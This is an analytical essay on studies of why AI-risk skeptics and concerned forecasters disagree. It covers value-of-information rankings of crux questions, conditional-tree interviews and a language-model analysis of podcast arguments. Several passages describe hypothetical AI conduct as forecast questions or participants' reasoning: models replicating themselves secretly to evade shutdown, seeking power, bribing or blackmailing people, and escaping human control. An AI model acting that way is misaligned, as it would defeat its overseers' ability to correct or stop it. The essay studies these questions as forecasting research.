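Answers based on the causal reading would also make the calculation wrong, because the researchers inferred each participant's forecast for a false *C* from the weighted-average rule, which holds only for evidential answers. Even when people read the question correctly, a small error in a stated forecast can produce a large error in the inferred one if *C* is likely. For example, the median concerned participant gave an 80% chance that the US would require developers to test AI systems before deploying them. A forecaster might agree with that and put the chance of catastrophe at 21%. If she says her forecast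 would still be 21% with such a law, it must also be 21% without one, and the question has no VOI for her. If she says 20% instead, the calculation gives 25% without the law. That one-point difference, which could easily come from rounding, would be enough to move a question from the bottom of the concerned group's ranking to about the middle.

### Different pictures of the same event

Two people can also read the same question and imagine different events. Alex Lawsen, whom Rosenberg and colleagues credit with this objection, gave the example of a question about whether an AI will resist shutdown. Someone who expects AI to be dangerous may picture a system holding out against powerful governments, while someone who doesn't may picture a harmless incident that barely meets the wording. They will give very different conditional forecasts and will seem to disagree about what the evidence means,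 though they might respond in the same way if one particular incident happened.

The METR question had this problem even within the skeptic group. Kim, who put catastrophe at 0.02%, would have moved to 5% if evaluators really found the abilities, because Kim imagined a self-copying AI working in secret that nobody could track down. Kim added that much depended on whether the result was real or the AI had only passed some researchers' toy threshold. James, another skeptic, did not think a yes would point to disaster, partly because models might have the abilities only in a very weak form. Better wording can reduce this problem, but it can't specify everything about a future event that would affect how people respond to it.

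### Ten minutes and an hour

FRI asked about some possible cruxes twice, once as a quick question and once in depth. One was whether two AI-caused disasters would occur by 2030, the second much worse than the first. In the in-depth version, the first disaster had to kill at least 10,000 people or do $1 billion of damage, and the second had to follow within three years and kill at least 100,000 or do $10 billion of damage.

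Concerned participants' median forecast of existential catastrophe if the disasters happened was 37% when they spent about ten minutes on the question, and 17% when they spent about an hour on an in-depth version. Their starting median without any condition was 25%, so the disasters went from being one of the group's strongest warning signs to a reason for reassurance. Participants may have used the extra time to consider how governments would react to a disaster on that scale. They also disagreed widely in the in-depth version, where one gave a 90% chance of extinction if the disasters happened and another gave 6%.

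FRI analysed 647 sets of forecasts, about a fifth fewer than the 814 that 22 people would have produced by answering all 37 questions. The two medians may therefore not describe exactly the same people, which could explain some of the change. Still, the reversal matters because most of the rankings rest on ten-minute forecasts. If an hour's thought can change the direction of a group's response, a precise VOI based on ten minutes' thought deserves little confidence.

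Missing answers also make the published medians harder to interpret. For the ten-minute version of the METR question, the concerned group's median forecast of catastrophe was 20% after a yes and 12% after a no. No consistent person who started at the group's median of 25% could give both answers, because a person's current forecast must lie between their forecasts for the two outcomes. The three medians come from different people's answers, drawn from different sets of responses. This is one reason to calculate from the forecasts of an actual pair, like Blake and Yael, rather than from group medians.

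The consistency check isn't very reassuring either. FRI dropped only 13 sets of forecasts, which the researchers consider an expected rate of honest mistakes for people who know what they are doing. But four of the 13 came from one question, whether superforecasters would become more worried, which was also the skeptics' most informative question by median VOI. The check is also stricter for some people than for others. A skeptic who puts the risk at 0.1% fails by giving a 5% chance to an event that would raise it to 3%, while a concerned participant at 25% could give almost any answer about the same event and pass. The researchers also point out that someone choosing numbers at random would sometimes be consistent.

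### Eleven people in each group

The researchers also tested how much their rankings depended on who took part. Many times over, they drew a new group of 11 at random from the original 11, allowing the same person to appear more than once, and recalculated the median VOI of every question. If one question ranked above another in nearly every redrawn group, its lead probably didn't depend on one or two people.

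A few questions passed this test. The concerned group's two leading questions stayed near the top almost regardless of who was in the group. The skeptics' leading question beat each of its rivals in about three-quarters of the redrawn groups, but much of the order below it was noise. Every new group was drawn from the same skeptics and concerned participants, so the test can't measure how typical those people were.

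The scores of several questions can't simply be added together. If one question is worth 5% of the maximum and another 4%, learning both answers might be worth much less than 9%, because the second could mostly repeat the first. It might also be worth more, if two surprises together would alarm someone whom neither would alarm alone. FRI did not ask for forecasts conditional on several events at once, though it was developing a separate method for this, called conditional trees.

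Conditional forecasts are also hard to check. If *C* doesn't happen, nobody finds out what the forecaster would have thought if it had. But FRI can still test the forecast for the outcome that occurs. Once the METR question has an answer, FRI could ask Blake and Yael for new forecasts and compare them with the ones they predicted. If evaluators have not found the abilities, Yael's new forecast should be near 19.4% unless other news has changed it. Comparing one pair would prove little, but doing the same across all 22 participants and dozens of questions would show whether people can predict their own changes of mind.

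## What the two groups named as cruxes, and what those left unexplained

The METR question that Blake and Yael answered was the best convergent crux for 49 of the 121 pairs of one skeptic and one concerned participant. It was about whether evaluators would find, by the end of 2030, that AI models could replicate, acquire resources and evade shutdown. The in-depth version came top for 33 pairs and the quick version for 16. The runner-up, whether an AI would write better AI-writing software and deploy it without anyone asking, came top for only seven. (Rosenberg and colleagues left the question about world economic growth out of this count because it runs to 2070.)

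The median skeptic gave the METR finding a 1% chance and the median concerned participant 25%. Eight of the 11 skeptics said 4% or less. Some concerned participants also thought it unlikely. Zoe, for example, doubted that a model could keep copies of itself hidden once people tried to shut it down, because activity on cloud computers leaves logs investigators can follow. The skeptics who gave higher forecasts tended to distrust the wording. Ash could imagine models meeting the conditions in an underwhelming way, and Eve thought safety organisations had strong incentives to announce that it had happened.

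Most of the expected convergence comes from the answer "no". If 2030 passes without such a finding, the median concerned participant would go from 25% to 22.8%, because several more years of progress would not have produced the abilities they feared. The median skeptic would stay at 0.1%. A "yes" would raise the median skeptic to 1% (0.25% according to an appendix to the report), but the skeptics thought a "yes" so unlikely that it adds little to the expected convergence.

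The concerned participants interpreted a "yes" differently. Five would have raised their forecasts by between 5 and 20 points, while two, including Ume, would have lowered theirs substantially. Zoe would have been slightly reassured that evaluators were doing their job well enough to catch this behaviour. Riley expected a finding to prompt better policy but also to mean that dangerous systems were closer, and could not say which effect would be larger.

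Answering the question would reduce disagreement much more for a few pairs than for Blake and Yael. Riley thought the finding slightly more likely than not, while Flint, a skeptic, gave it a 1% chance. Learning the answer should remove about 23% of their disagreement. For other pairs, it would make no difference or would increase their disagreement.

The report names one other relatively strong convergent crux, a hundredfold drop within a month in the computing needed to match the best performance on a major benchmark. Both groups took this as a sign that AI was improving itself. But for the median pair it would remove only 1.4% of the disagreement, compared with 2.8% for whether a robot could assemble a complicated model car from written instructions.

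### The question that would drive them apart

For the most divergent crux due by 2030, participants forecast whether at least three of five people who work on alignment would say by then that their own probability of existential catastrophe from AI had halved. The five were Paul Christiano, Nate Soares, Neel Nanda, Richard Ngo and Rohin Shah.

The median pair on this question was Riley, at 30%, and Claire, a skeptic at 0.0000001%. Riley gave the researchers a 20% chance of changing their minds. Riley's forecast would drop to 15% if they did and rise to 33.8% if they didn't. Claire gave it a 1% chance and would not have changed her forecast either way. Both thought the researchers probably wouldn't change their minds, so the most likely outcome is that Riley becomes more worried, Claire's forecast stays the same, and the gap grows from 30 points to about 34. Allowing for both possible outcomes,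 FRI expected their disagreement to grow by about 10% on its own measure.

Claire's number looks like a typo. Only one participant started at 0.0000001%, and that person later said it was a typo and changed it to 0.0001%. The correction hardly matters, because the disagreement would still grow by about 11% with the new figure.

Seven of the nine skeptics who answered this question would not have changed their forecasts, and the other two would have become less worried. Gus explained that these researchers seemed to think very differently from him. If they could not convince him now, he saw no reason to follow them when they changed their minds, unless he knew why.

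Another question looked strongly divergent until participants spent longer on it. It was based on 12 tentative ideas for US policy on AI that Luke Muehlhauser of Open Philanthropy published in April 2023. In the quick version, participants forecast whether the government would be carrying out at least four of them by 2030, and the question was expected to widen the median pair's disagreement by 7%. The in-depth version raised the number to five and had almost no expected effect. The median concerned participant's forecast fell from 65% to 36%, while the median skeptic's rose from 15% to 50%, even though five policies are harder to achieve than four.

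### Two lists with little in common

The table shows the questions due by 2030 with the highest median VOI for each group. The first five are the skeptics' and the last four are the concerned group's. The concerned group's top five included both versions of the METR question, but the table shows only the in-depth one. The last two columns give the median VOI as a percentage of the maximum.

| What would happen by 2030 | Chance, skeptics | Chance, concerned | VOI, skeptics | VOI, concerned |
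|---|---|---|---|---|
| The median superforecaster from the 2022 tournament puts the risk from AI at 5% or more | 5% | 30% | 1.15% | 0.43% |
| Top superforecasters give at least a 90% chance that technology able to cause human extinction will exist by 2100 | 20% | 40% | 0.45% | 0% |
| An AI changes or heavily influences a democratic election on its own initiative | 0.3% | 2% | 0.03% | 0.09% |
| Developers try to disable an expensive AI system after it seeks power | 5% | 30% | 0.04% | 0.38% |
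| A body including the US and China promotes and checks AI safety standards | 15% | 25% | 0.03% | 0.71% |
| Three of the five alignment researchers halve their estimates | 3% | 20% | 0% | 2.43% |
| Two major powers are formally at war for at least a year | 2% | 11.5% | under 0.01% | 2.04% |
| METR or a similar project finds the dangerous abilities | 1% | 25% | 0.90% | 1.35% |
| Most people who have thought carefully about alignment accept a theoretical solution | 5% | 5% | 0.01% | 1.51% |

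Rosenberg and colleagues conclude that the groups were uncertain about different things, so investigating what worries one group would often do little to persuade the other. The concerned participants' list is mostly about alignment, while the skeptics' list has more to do with lethal technology and AI visibly seeking power. This fits the skeptics' view that killing everyone would be hard and that nobody has shown AI systems to be power-seeking by nature.

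The lack of overlap depends partly on the ranking method. The questions were ranked by absolute VOI, which put the METR question eighth for the skeptics. Ranked by VOI as a percentage of the maximum, it comes second for them, at 0.90%, and is near the top of both lists. The order of the skeptics' remaining questions is too uncertain to conclude much from.

All these percentages are low because people in the same group cared about different questions. When the researchers used each participant's own best question, the median was 5.3% of the maximum for the concerned group and 9.5% for the skeptics. A list of the group's best questions therefore understates how much an individual might learn by 2030.

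### Waiting for their own side

Each group's most informative question was whether people like themselves would change their minds. If the median superforecaster put the risk at 5% or more, the median skeptic would put it at 1%. Two of the skeptics' top questions depended on what superforecasters would think. A panel chosen by the concerned group would judge whether anyone had solved alignment.

The two groups distrusted each other to different degrees. The concerned participants would learn something if superforecasters changed their minds, though much less than if alignment researchers did. The median skeptic would learn nothing from alignment researchers changing their minds.

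This could be conformity, but Rosenberg and colleagues think participants were more likely treating their peers as a source of evidence. If people whose judgement you trust have become much more worried by 2030, they have probably seen something that would worry you too. You learn less when people whose reasoning you think is faulty change their minds, since they may have done so for another bad reason. The researchers could not distinguish between the two explanations.

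Either way, a question about peers makes a poor crux for two people trying to learn why they disagree. Some event or argument will cause a superforecaster to change her mind in 2030 if she does, and the two people need to find it. Ruth and Omar would have learned little about AI agents if Omar had said he would accept Ruth's claim once his friends did.

### Questions that moved neither median

Six questions had no value of information for the median person in either group:

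- **Growth.** The US economy grows by an average of at least 4% a year between 2023 and 2030. (Skeptics 10%, concerned 25%.)
- **Articles and apps.** AI systems working alone produce at least five review articles in reputable academic journals and five apps that reach Apple's top ten. (5% and 20%.)
- **Demonstrations of instrumental convergence.** At least four peer-reviewed studies, in different domains, show AI models adopting the goals that would help with almost any aim, such as gaining resources. (14% and 65%.)
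- **Outside experts on instrumental convergence.** At least 40% of a panel of biologists, neuroscientists, anthropologists and complexity researchers agree that most sufficiently intelligent agents would pursue such goals. (30% and 50%.)
- **Party politics.** Supporters of one US party are at least twice as likely as supporters of the other to call AI a top priority. (20% and 20%.)
- **Testing.** The US government requires developers to test AI systems before deploying them. (10% and 80%.)

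The two groups' medians on testing were 70 points apart, the widest gap on any of the 37 questions. But learning the answer would not have changed either group's median forecast of catastrophe. So people can disagree strongly about something related to AI risk without that disagreement explaining why they differ about the risk.

More than half the participants in each group did not think economic growth was relevant, which surprised the researchers because people often treat growth as an early sign of transformative AI. Some participants pointed out that the US economy had grown by more than 4% a year in the late 1990s, so another such period would not be very surprising. Others doubted that AI would be responsible, or thought the growth could be a good or a bad sign.

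The two questions on instrumental convergence are harder to interpret, because both groups had named the idea as one of the best arguments for concern. Ume thought instrumental goals would be easy to demonstrate, so a few more papers would not mean much. Wesley, another concerned participant, said the forecast depended so heavily on who was judging that it was close to meaningless. Rosenberg and colleagues suspect the wording was the problem, since better-defined questions about power-seeking did somewhat better. All six were quick questions, and participants mostly gave only brief reasons.

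Progress on particular skills also mattered little. Both groups thought it likely that AI would reliably write 10,000 lines of faultless code by 2030, with medians of 70% for the skeptics and 65% for the concerned. The skeptics gave AI a 20% chance of solving one of several famous unsolved problems in mathematics, and the concerned gave it 10%. Neither achievement would have changed the median skeptic's forecast of catastrophe. For the median concerned participant, each was worth less than half a percent of the maximum.

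In the accompanying release of data and code, the Forecasting Research Institute's *adversarial collab*, a forecaster called Eve put the chance of existential catastrophe at 3%. Eve also gave a 15% chance that AI would be behind at least half of the ten most expensive cyberattacks before 2030 and that a security breach would kill or injure at least 100 people. Eve's forecast of existential catastrophe would stay at 3% even if both happened, so Eve did not think this kind of harm would make catastrophe more likely.

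### Red flags

A red flag is an event that would greatly increase someone's forecast if it happened, however unlikely it is. The pair of escalating AI-caused disasters was one for the skeptics. The median skeptic would have raised their forecast from 0.1% to 1.3%, but gave the disasters only about a 1 in 400 chance of happening. Skeptics tended to argue that AI would not be able to do much harm by 2030 and that society would respond well to early signs of trouble. Two worsening disasters would be evidence against both beliefs.

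One red flag for the concerned group was a declared war between major powers. If one happened, the group's median participant would put the chance of existential catastrophe at 40%. The group gave such a war an 11.5% chance, which was high enough to also make it one of their best cruxes.

The researchers also looked for green flags, events that would reassure people. For the skeptics, these were signs of a slowdown. If corporate investment in AI fell to a quarter of its 2021 level, the median skeptic would halve their forecast to 0.05%. The concerned group's strongest green flag was a widely accepted theoretical solution to alignment, which would bring the median participant down to 2%. Both groups gave this a 5% chance, but it would not have moved the median skeptic. The skeptics may have cared little for theory, or they may not have trusted a panel chosen by their opponents, and their answers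 don't show which.

### Why events before 2030 settle so little

Even the best near-term crux would remove only about 5% of the median pair's disagreement. One reason is that 2030 is early for someone who expects AI to become dangerous in the 2080s. Such a person has no reason to expect much warning this decade, or to be reassured if none comes. The participants may also have missed better questions, and Rosenberg and colleagues invite readers to suggest some.

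They also argue that people who disagree a lot are unlikely to have any single question that would greatly reduce the disagreement, because if such a question existed, they would already disagree less. This does not follow if they also disagree about the answer to the question. The report itself gives a counterexample with two hypothetical forecasters. The first puts the probability of extinction at 1% and the second at 40%, but both would go to 90% if AI caused explosive economic growth by 2030. They differ because the first gives such growth a 1% chance and the second gives it 44%. Learning whether it happened would remove over 99% of their disagreement. A crux like that was mathematically possible, but the participants did not find one.

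### Powerful AI this century, and a gap of four hundred years

A survey on a wider range of outcomes, suggested by one participant, showed where the groups' expectations diverge. Both groups thought powerful AI was likely by 2100, with median probabilities of 90% for the skeptics and 88% for the concerned. The survey defined powerful AI as AI that exceeds human cognitive performance in more than 95% of economically relevant domains, as judged by a panel of economists. Doubt that such systems will arrive this century therefore can't explain much of the disagreement.

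The groups differed far more about what would happen next. The median concerned participant gave a 12% chance that AI would intentionally cause extinction by 2100, and a 3% chance that it would do so by accident. The skeptics' medians were 0.02% and 0.01%. The groups were closer on the chance that people would deliberately use AI to cause extinction, with medians of 0.5% for the concerned group and 0.03% for the skeptics.

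On the whole, the skeptics expected AI to change less, for better as well as for worse. The concerned were more hopeful about the best outcomes. They gave a 38% chance that powerful AI would be in use by 2100 and that people in a typical country would rate their lives above 8 out of 10, while the skeptics gave this 13.5%. For comparison, the median country in the early 2020s, Bolivia, scored about 5.7. The skeptics put more weight on a world where people rated their lives between 4 and 8 (25.5%, against 10% for the concerned) and on one where powerful AI existed but hardly anyone used it (20.4%, against 4%).

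Participants then forecast when at least one of three harms would occur: extinction caused by AI, the loss of half the world's population, or a fall in average life ratings below 4 out of 10. The harms could result from misuse, misalignment or accident.

| When one of the harms first occurs | Skeptics | Concerned |
|---|---|---|
| Before 2100 | 7.6% | 35% |
| Between 2100 and 2200 | 12% | 3% |
| Between 2200 and 3023 | 20% | 1% |
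| Not in the next thousand years | 70% | 60% |

The figures of 30% and 40% for severe harm within a thousand years come from the last row. The skeptics' column adds up to more than 100% because medians taken across different people need not sum to 100%. The concerned expected any great harm from AI to come soon, while the skeptics spread the danger over many centuries.

Rosenberg and colleagues call this substantial evidence that the disagreement shrinks over longer periods and a broader range of harms. It does shrink, but partly because the range includes both human extinction and a surveillance state that makes people miserable. For the period before 2100, the skeptics assigned almost all of their probability to outcomes that humanity would survive, while the concerned assigned much of theirs to extinction. For later centuries, the survey asked only about the harms as a group. So although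 the two groups agreed on roughly a one-in-three chance of something terrible, their answers don't show whether the skeptics expected eventual extinction or only unhappier lives.

The groups also disagreed about when AI would displace humans as the main force shaping the future and have as much power over humans as humans had over other species in 2023. The concerned group's median date was 2045 and the skeptics' was 2450. Three skeptics answered "never", which implies that they thought the change less than 50% likely. Some participants did not think it would necessarily be bad.

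The skeptics expected machines to outperform people at nearly all mental work by 2100, but not to take charge for another 350 years. To understand this gap, the researchers read the skeptics' written reasons and called three of them. The skeptics argued that the remaining 5% of tasks could be important and hard to automate, as the last stages of developing self-driving cars had been. They thought that AI's physical skills would lag behind its mental ones, and that it would need physical skills to gain control of resources. Two of the three interviewed expected diminishing returns from training on text, but said they would expect faster progress if AI could learn from sensory experience as humans do. Skeptics also thought that AI might remain a tool, that human institutions or other AIs might keep it under control, or that people and machines might gradually merge.

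Someone who accepts these arguments can, without contradiction, forecast powerful AI this century and very little risk of extinction from it. But the arguments are an after-the-fact explanation of a median date, based partly on only three interviews. The survey had no question about how likely the skeptics thought each obstacle was, so its results can't show which obstacle, if any, accounts for the four centuries.

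### Would explosive growth be good news?

The median concerned participant gave a 43% chance that, in some year by 2070, world output would exceed its previous peak by more than 15%. The median skeptic gave 2%. The highest forecast among the skeptics, 11.2%, was below the lowest among the concerned participants, 15%. The concerned group's most informative question was also about explosive growth. It scored 8.9% of the maximum for that group and 0.02% for the skeptics.

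With such different expectations, it looks like an ideal crux. But the participants could not agree, even within their own groups, on what such growth would mean:

| If explosive growth occurs | Skeptics | Concerned |
|---|---|---|
| Risk is higher | 5 | 5 |
| Risk is lower | 2 | 6 |
| No difference | 4 | 0 |

Vincent and Stella, both in the concerned group, disagreed about whether explosive growth would point to a higher or lower risk of existential catastrophe. Vincent thought that AI able to transform the economy would have a lot in common with AI able to destroy humanity, and would put the risk at 60% with explosive growth and about 14% without it. Stella noticed that the definition of output excluded anything produced by AI outside human control, so growth would mean that people had learned to control very capable systems. A catastrophe would then require some later system to escape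 both the methods that had worked before and the AIs already under control. Stella would put the risk at 1% with growth and about 20% without it.

Their numbers imply current forecasts of about 30% for Vincent and 10% for Stella, but Stella's would be the higher of the two if there were no explosive growth by 2070. Some of the split may come from the exclusion that Stella noticed, which others may have overlooked or given less weight. Wording was not the only cause, though. Xander, also in the concerned group, reasoned that if humanity had survived a year of explosive growth, it would already have survived the arrival of AI far beyond human ability.

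For the median pair of a skeptic and a concerned participant, learning whether AI will cause explosive growth would increase disagreement by about 5%. Rosenberg and colleagues point out that people often debate this question, and suggest they should spend more time on what explosive growth would imply about the danger from AI.

### Two ways of reasoning about the unprecedented

The forecasts show where the groups differed, but explaining why they reasoned differently requires interpretation. Rosenberg and colleagues based their explanation on forum posts, calls and a final survey, and illustrated each theme with quotations. They seldom say how many people held a view, and they acknowledge that analyzing the groups' broader outlooks in detail was beyond the project's scope. They name four main sources of disagreement: how long AI will take to far surpass humans, how often it will acquire goals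 that lead to extinction, how hard killing everyone will remain, and how well society will respond.

On the first, skeptics thought that truly dangerous AI would require new conceptual breakthroughs and much better robots. Gus doubted that making existing models larger would produce anything with a will of its own. Ume thought that cleverly combining existing methods and adding computing power would be enough. Quentin, another concerned participant, added that an AI might not need robots, since it could bribe or blackmail people into acting for it, or achieve many of its goals through computers.

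The argument about goals began with a disagreement over what an AI would do if nobody gave it a reason to kill. Skeptics thought an AI could have a vast range of goals, few of which would require human extinction. Blake pointed out that people kill the cockroaches in their kitchens, but nobody has tried to hunt down every cockroach on Earth. Other skeptics argued that violence is risky and uses up resources, and that systems trained on human writing would probably absorb human values.

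The concerned group replied that an AI could kill people without having their deaths as its goal. Riley expected a badly misaligned system to take energy and materials that people needed, and to remove people who got in its way. Stella argued that a system might imitate human behaviour in training without sharing the thinking behind it, and then behave differently in a new situation. Stella also thought somebody would eventually give a highly intelligent system an unlimited goal, and that safer systems might be too restricted to stop it.

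These arguments reflected the contrast Teshi had drawn between skeptics, who thought extinction required many steps, and concerned participants, who thought survival did. Three skeptics named the long chain of events needed for extinction as their main disagreement with the other side. Wesley, by contrast, told Blake on a call that the future could go many ways and that very few of them left humans alive.

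Both approaches are legitimate but easy to abuse. Someone who divides the path to extinction into ten steps instead of four will get a lower probability unless she raises the probability of each step to match. Dividing the path to survival into more steps raises the probability of extinction in the same way. A consistent forecaster should get the same answer from both methods. The answers often differed, which suggests that the choice of method affected the forecasts, or that people chose the method that suited what they already believed.

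The groups also differed over evidence. Skeptics gave more weight to base rates, or how often similar things have happened before. Most technologies have taken longer to spread than enthusiasts expected, and many predicted disasters, such as the failure of the world's computers in the year 2000, never came. Blake suspected that any theory less well grounded than mathematics would fail in practice. The concerned group thought such comparisons were of little use for something as new as AI, and was more willing to trust an argument with several steps. Wesley thought the basic case was simple: people are trying to build something powerful enough to kill everyone, they are making progress, and they don't know how to control its goals.

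This contrast is real but easy to exaggerate. The concerned also used a base rate, drawn from the many large animals that humans drove to extinction when they arrived. One of them lowered their forecast from 22.9% to 17.5% after learning that the record for other human species was less bleak than they had thought. Skeptics also made theoretical arguments, such as that deception would do an AI more harm than good. Although the researchers say that skeptics would respond to real demonstrations of danger, four peer-reviewed demonstrations of instrumental convergence would not have moved the median skeptic.

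Both groups accepted that extraordinary claims require extraordinary evidence, but they disagreed about which claim was extraordinary. For the skeptics it was that a species which had survived for hundreds of thousands of years would die out within a lifetime, while for the concerned it was that humans would go on living safely beside something much more intelligent than themselves. Each side could therefore demand proof from the other without feeling much need to supply its own. A concerned participant who asked for a specific flaw in the argument would be told that the distant future is hard to predict, and a skeptic who asked how exactly an AI would kill everyone might not get a detailed answer.

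Rosenberg and colleagues argue that if the groups disagreed only about facts concerning AI, people would change their minds when they learned new facts. But participants learned few new facts in eight weeks, and the cruxes covered only some of the facts they might learn later. The small expected change in their views could reflect either a deep difference in outlook or a factual disagreement about the years after 2030. To tell these apart, the researchers would like to know whether the same people would divide the same way on other subjects, and whether those who trust long theoretical arguments forecast more or less accurately. This project could not show either, because nearly all its questions were about AI and most had yet to resolve.

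## Finding cruxes without bringing the opponents together

The 2023 exercise took two months, and the median skeptic spent 80 paid hours on it. Researchers have also looked for cruxes by interviewing people separately, analysing their public statements, and asking language models. These methods take less of the opponents' time, or none, but they make it easier to mistake a disagreement for a crux. A neighbour who overheard Ana and Bea might notice that they disagree about the cellar, the garden and the noise from the road, but only the sisters can say which of these would change their minds about the house.

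### Interviews that end in a tree

Between May 2022 and October 2023, FRI developed an interview that produces a conditional tree, a diagram of events that would raise or lower the probability of some final outcome. In an example from *Conditional Trees* (McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2024), learning that someone has been vaccinated might halve their chance of catching a disease, and learning that they have also been exposed to it might then multiply that chance by 3.5.

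FRI's final outcome was human extinction from AI by 2100, defined as in the 2022 tournament. The team interviewed 21 experts on AI or existential risk and three superforecasters, for about an hour each. It found the experts through its funders and its own contacts. Thirteen of the experts put the risk above 10%, and only one put it below 1%.

The interviewer spent about ten minutes explaining how trees work, then asked for the interviewee's probability of extinction. The interviewee thought of events that would be warning signs by an early date, such as 2030, picked one, and gave a new probability of extinction assuming it had happened. The interviewee did the same for two later dates, so a typical tree followed one path of increasingly serious warnings. Each event had to have at least a 10% chance, in some cases assuming an earlier one had occurred. FRI promised $1,000 to anyone whose interview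 led to one of the most valuable questions.

Most of the ideas were too vague to forecast. One expert's idea, for example, was the development of advanced AI that plans and is strategically aware. FRI staff turned the ideas into 75 questions with resolution rules, and adjusted the thresholds so that the answers would not be nearly certain in advance.

Eight superforecasters, all of whom took part in the 2023 exercise as skeptics, spent about a minute on each question. FRI used their answers to choose which questions deserved more time, and they eventually spent about 20 minutes on each of 13. Eleven experts who were worried about AI rated a few questions each, so only four to six experts rated any one question. These were the average values of information, as a percentage of the maximum, for some of the leading questions:

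| What would happen | By | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI systems cause over a million deaths that nobody intended, and experts think the world's response has not reduced the danger | 2050 | 6.34% | Not asked |
| AI systems keep many people from their money, voting, moving freely, the internet, or some housing or jobs | 2030 | 3.55% | 1.26% |
| Revenue from deep learning doubles every two years | 2030 | 1.68% | 0.64% |
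| Developers shut down an expensive AI system after it seeks power | 2050 | 1.59% | 3.00% |
| Spending on AI is high, alignment looks very difficult, and politicians pay it too little attention | 2070 | 0.54% | 10.19% |
| No AI system is both highly capable and apparently aligned | 2070 | 0.37% | 14.71% |

The experts expected to learn roughly nine times as much from the later questions as from those that resolve by 2030, so most of the evidence that might change their minds is decades away.

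The superforecasters' averages depend heavily on individuals. One of them gave only a 0.5% chance that AI systems would shut so many people out of ordinary life by 2030, but would have raised their forecast of extinction from 0.1% to 10% if it happened. The question was worth 25% of the maximum for that person and about half a percent on average for the other seven, who would hardly have changed their forecasts. The experts would have nearly doubled theirs, from about 17% to 32%. So although this question ranked first for both groups among those due by 2030, a "yes" would leave most pairs further apart in percentage points.

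To find out whether the interviews were worthwhile, FRI compared the questions they produced with ten of the most popular AI questions on the forecasting sites Metaculus and Manifold Markets. The superforecasters rated both sets. Among questions due by 2030, those from the interviews were nine times as informative on average (p = .025, meaning that a gap this large would be unlikely if both sets were equally informative). Among later questions, they were eleven times as informative, but the scores varied so much that the difference could easily be due to chance.

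The comparison was biased towards the interviews, because the same superforecasters had already helped to choose the best of the 75 questions. FRI chose the platform questions for their popularity, and people often forecast an event because it interests them, not because it bears on extinction. The better questions were also not very informative, and those due by 2030 scored an average of 1.2% of the maximum.

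Trees can also show how several events together would change a forecast. Seven of the superforecasters considered all 16 combinations of answers to four top questions. Three of the questions are in the table: the unintended deaths, the loss of access to ordinary life, and the power-seeking system. The fourth was whether experts would conclude that someone could soon make a pathogen capable of causing extinction. The group's average forecast would rise to 10.7 times its current level if all four events happened and fall to 0.3 times that level if none did.

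Between July 2023 and this survey in early 2024, two of the seven roughly quadrupled their forecasts of extinction, one from 0.1% to 0.4% and the other from 1% to 4.2%. The other five did not change theirs. The two increases were bigger than the changes most skeptics made in two months of debate. McCaslin and colleagues suggest that either the news of those months or the work of thinking through the combinations may have caused them.

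The best evidence on whether observers can identify other people's cruxes comes from a failed attempt to use stand-ins for experts. The experts had little time to rate questions, so five FRI staff and collaborators who knew the worried experts well stood in for them in the first round. For questions due by 2030, the stand-ins' rankings were roughly the reverse of the experts'. As a check, FRI had kept one randomly chosen question from the bottom half of the list, on whether AI systems would buy goods and services on their own, and the experts ranked it second. The stand-ins did moderately well on questions due later, and the comparison is rough because there were so few experts. Still, people who had talked with these experts at length could not reliably say which events would change the experts' minds.

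### Arguments taken from podcasts

A recorded interview can't answer follow-up questions, but the speaker has often given reasons at length. Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026), in *Why They Disagree*, analysed the Lex Fridman Podcast, a series of long conversations, many of them with AI researchers and executives. They used 491 episodes released between April 2018 and March 2026. Language models did most of the work, in five steps:

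1. Two models, DeepSeek and Claude, separately summarise what each guest said about the risks and effects of AI. A third, GPT-4.1, compares their summaries with the transcript and writes a final version. The three divide the work in much the same way at each later step.
2. The models break each summary into conclusions and the premises behind them. They label every premise as a current fact, a forecast, a causal claim, a value judgement or a definition, and add premises that the guest seems to have assumed without saying so.
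3. They sort the conclusions by topic and mark each as optimistic, pessimistic or neutral. On existential risk, they found 87 optimistic conclusions and 106 pessimistic ones.
4. They pair each optimistic conclusion with each pessimistic one and check whether the same person could hold both. On existential risk, they judged that nobody could do so for 7,526 of the 9,182 pairs.
5. Within each of these pairs, they look for premises that contradict each other. They then judge whether each contradiction would disappear if the speakers settled another one. If it would not, they call it a root.

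The AI researcher Yann LeCun, for example, argued that people overstate the catastrophic risks and that gradual development will make them manageable. The computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy argued that nobody can guarantee permanent control of a superintelligence. They appeared on different episodes, and the models found seven contradictions between them, three of which were roots:

- Will AI's abilities grow slowly enough for safety measures to keep up?
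- If some AI systems go rogue, can good ones stop them?
- People have found countermeasures to earlier technologies, but will they do so for a danger that allows no second chance?

The other four depended on the first root. One of them was about whether making AI systems better also makes them safer.

A bystander could learn a lot from this clear map of the argument, but a root is not necessarily a crux. The models identify roots by whether settling one contradiction would settle others, not by whether it would change either man's conclusion. LeCun reaches his conclusion through three separate arguments, so he might give up a premise in one and rely on the other two. The map also has no probabilities, so it can't show which premises matter most to either conclusion.

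To find out what kind of dispute this is, Koçak and colleagues compared the types of premise that speakers used with the types they disagreed about. For existential risk, the average shares were:

| Type of premise | Share of all premises | Share of root disagreements |
|---|---|---|
| Causal claims | 28.6% | 40.1% |
| Forecasts | 10.7% | 25.7% |
| Current facts | 38.6% | 19.0% |
| Value judgements | 16.6% | 11.1% |

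Definitions make up the rest. The researchers conclude that experts disagree mainly about causes and predictions, not morals. They found the same pattern in arguments about jobs. Values and definitions seemed to matter more in arguments about AI companions, where people differ over what counts as a real relationship, but there were too few conclusions on that topic to be sure.

Two doctoral students checked the second step by extracting conclusions and premises from 30 summaries themselves, then reviewing what the models had produced from the same ones. In late 2025, one or both had reservations about 11 of 109 chains of reasoning and reported arguments that the models had missed. After the researchers revised the system, the students accepted 196 of 200 chains without reservation and found nothing that the models had invented.

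That is good evidence that the models can extract an argument from a summary, although the result may be worse on new summaries because the students used the same 30 both times. The main finding depends on later steps, and the students did not check whether the models had found the right contradictions or correctly separated the roots from the rest. The models also had to infer about two-fifths of the speakers' value judgements, which were left unstated.

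Koçak and colleagues say that the 2023 exercise independently reached the same conclusion, but that exercise could hardly have reached any other. FRI asked participants how likely a catastrophe was, so the exercise would not have revealed a disagreement between two people who agreed on the probability but differed over how much the loss of future generations would matter.

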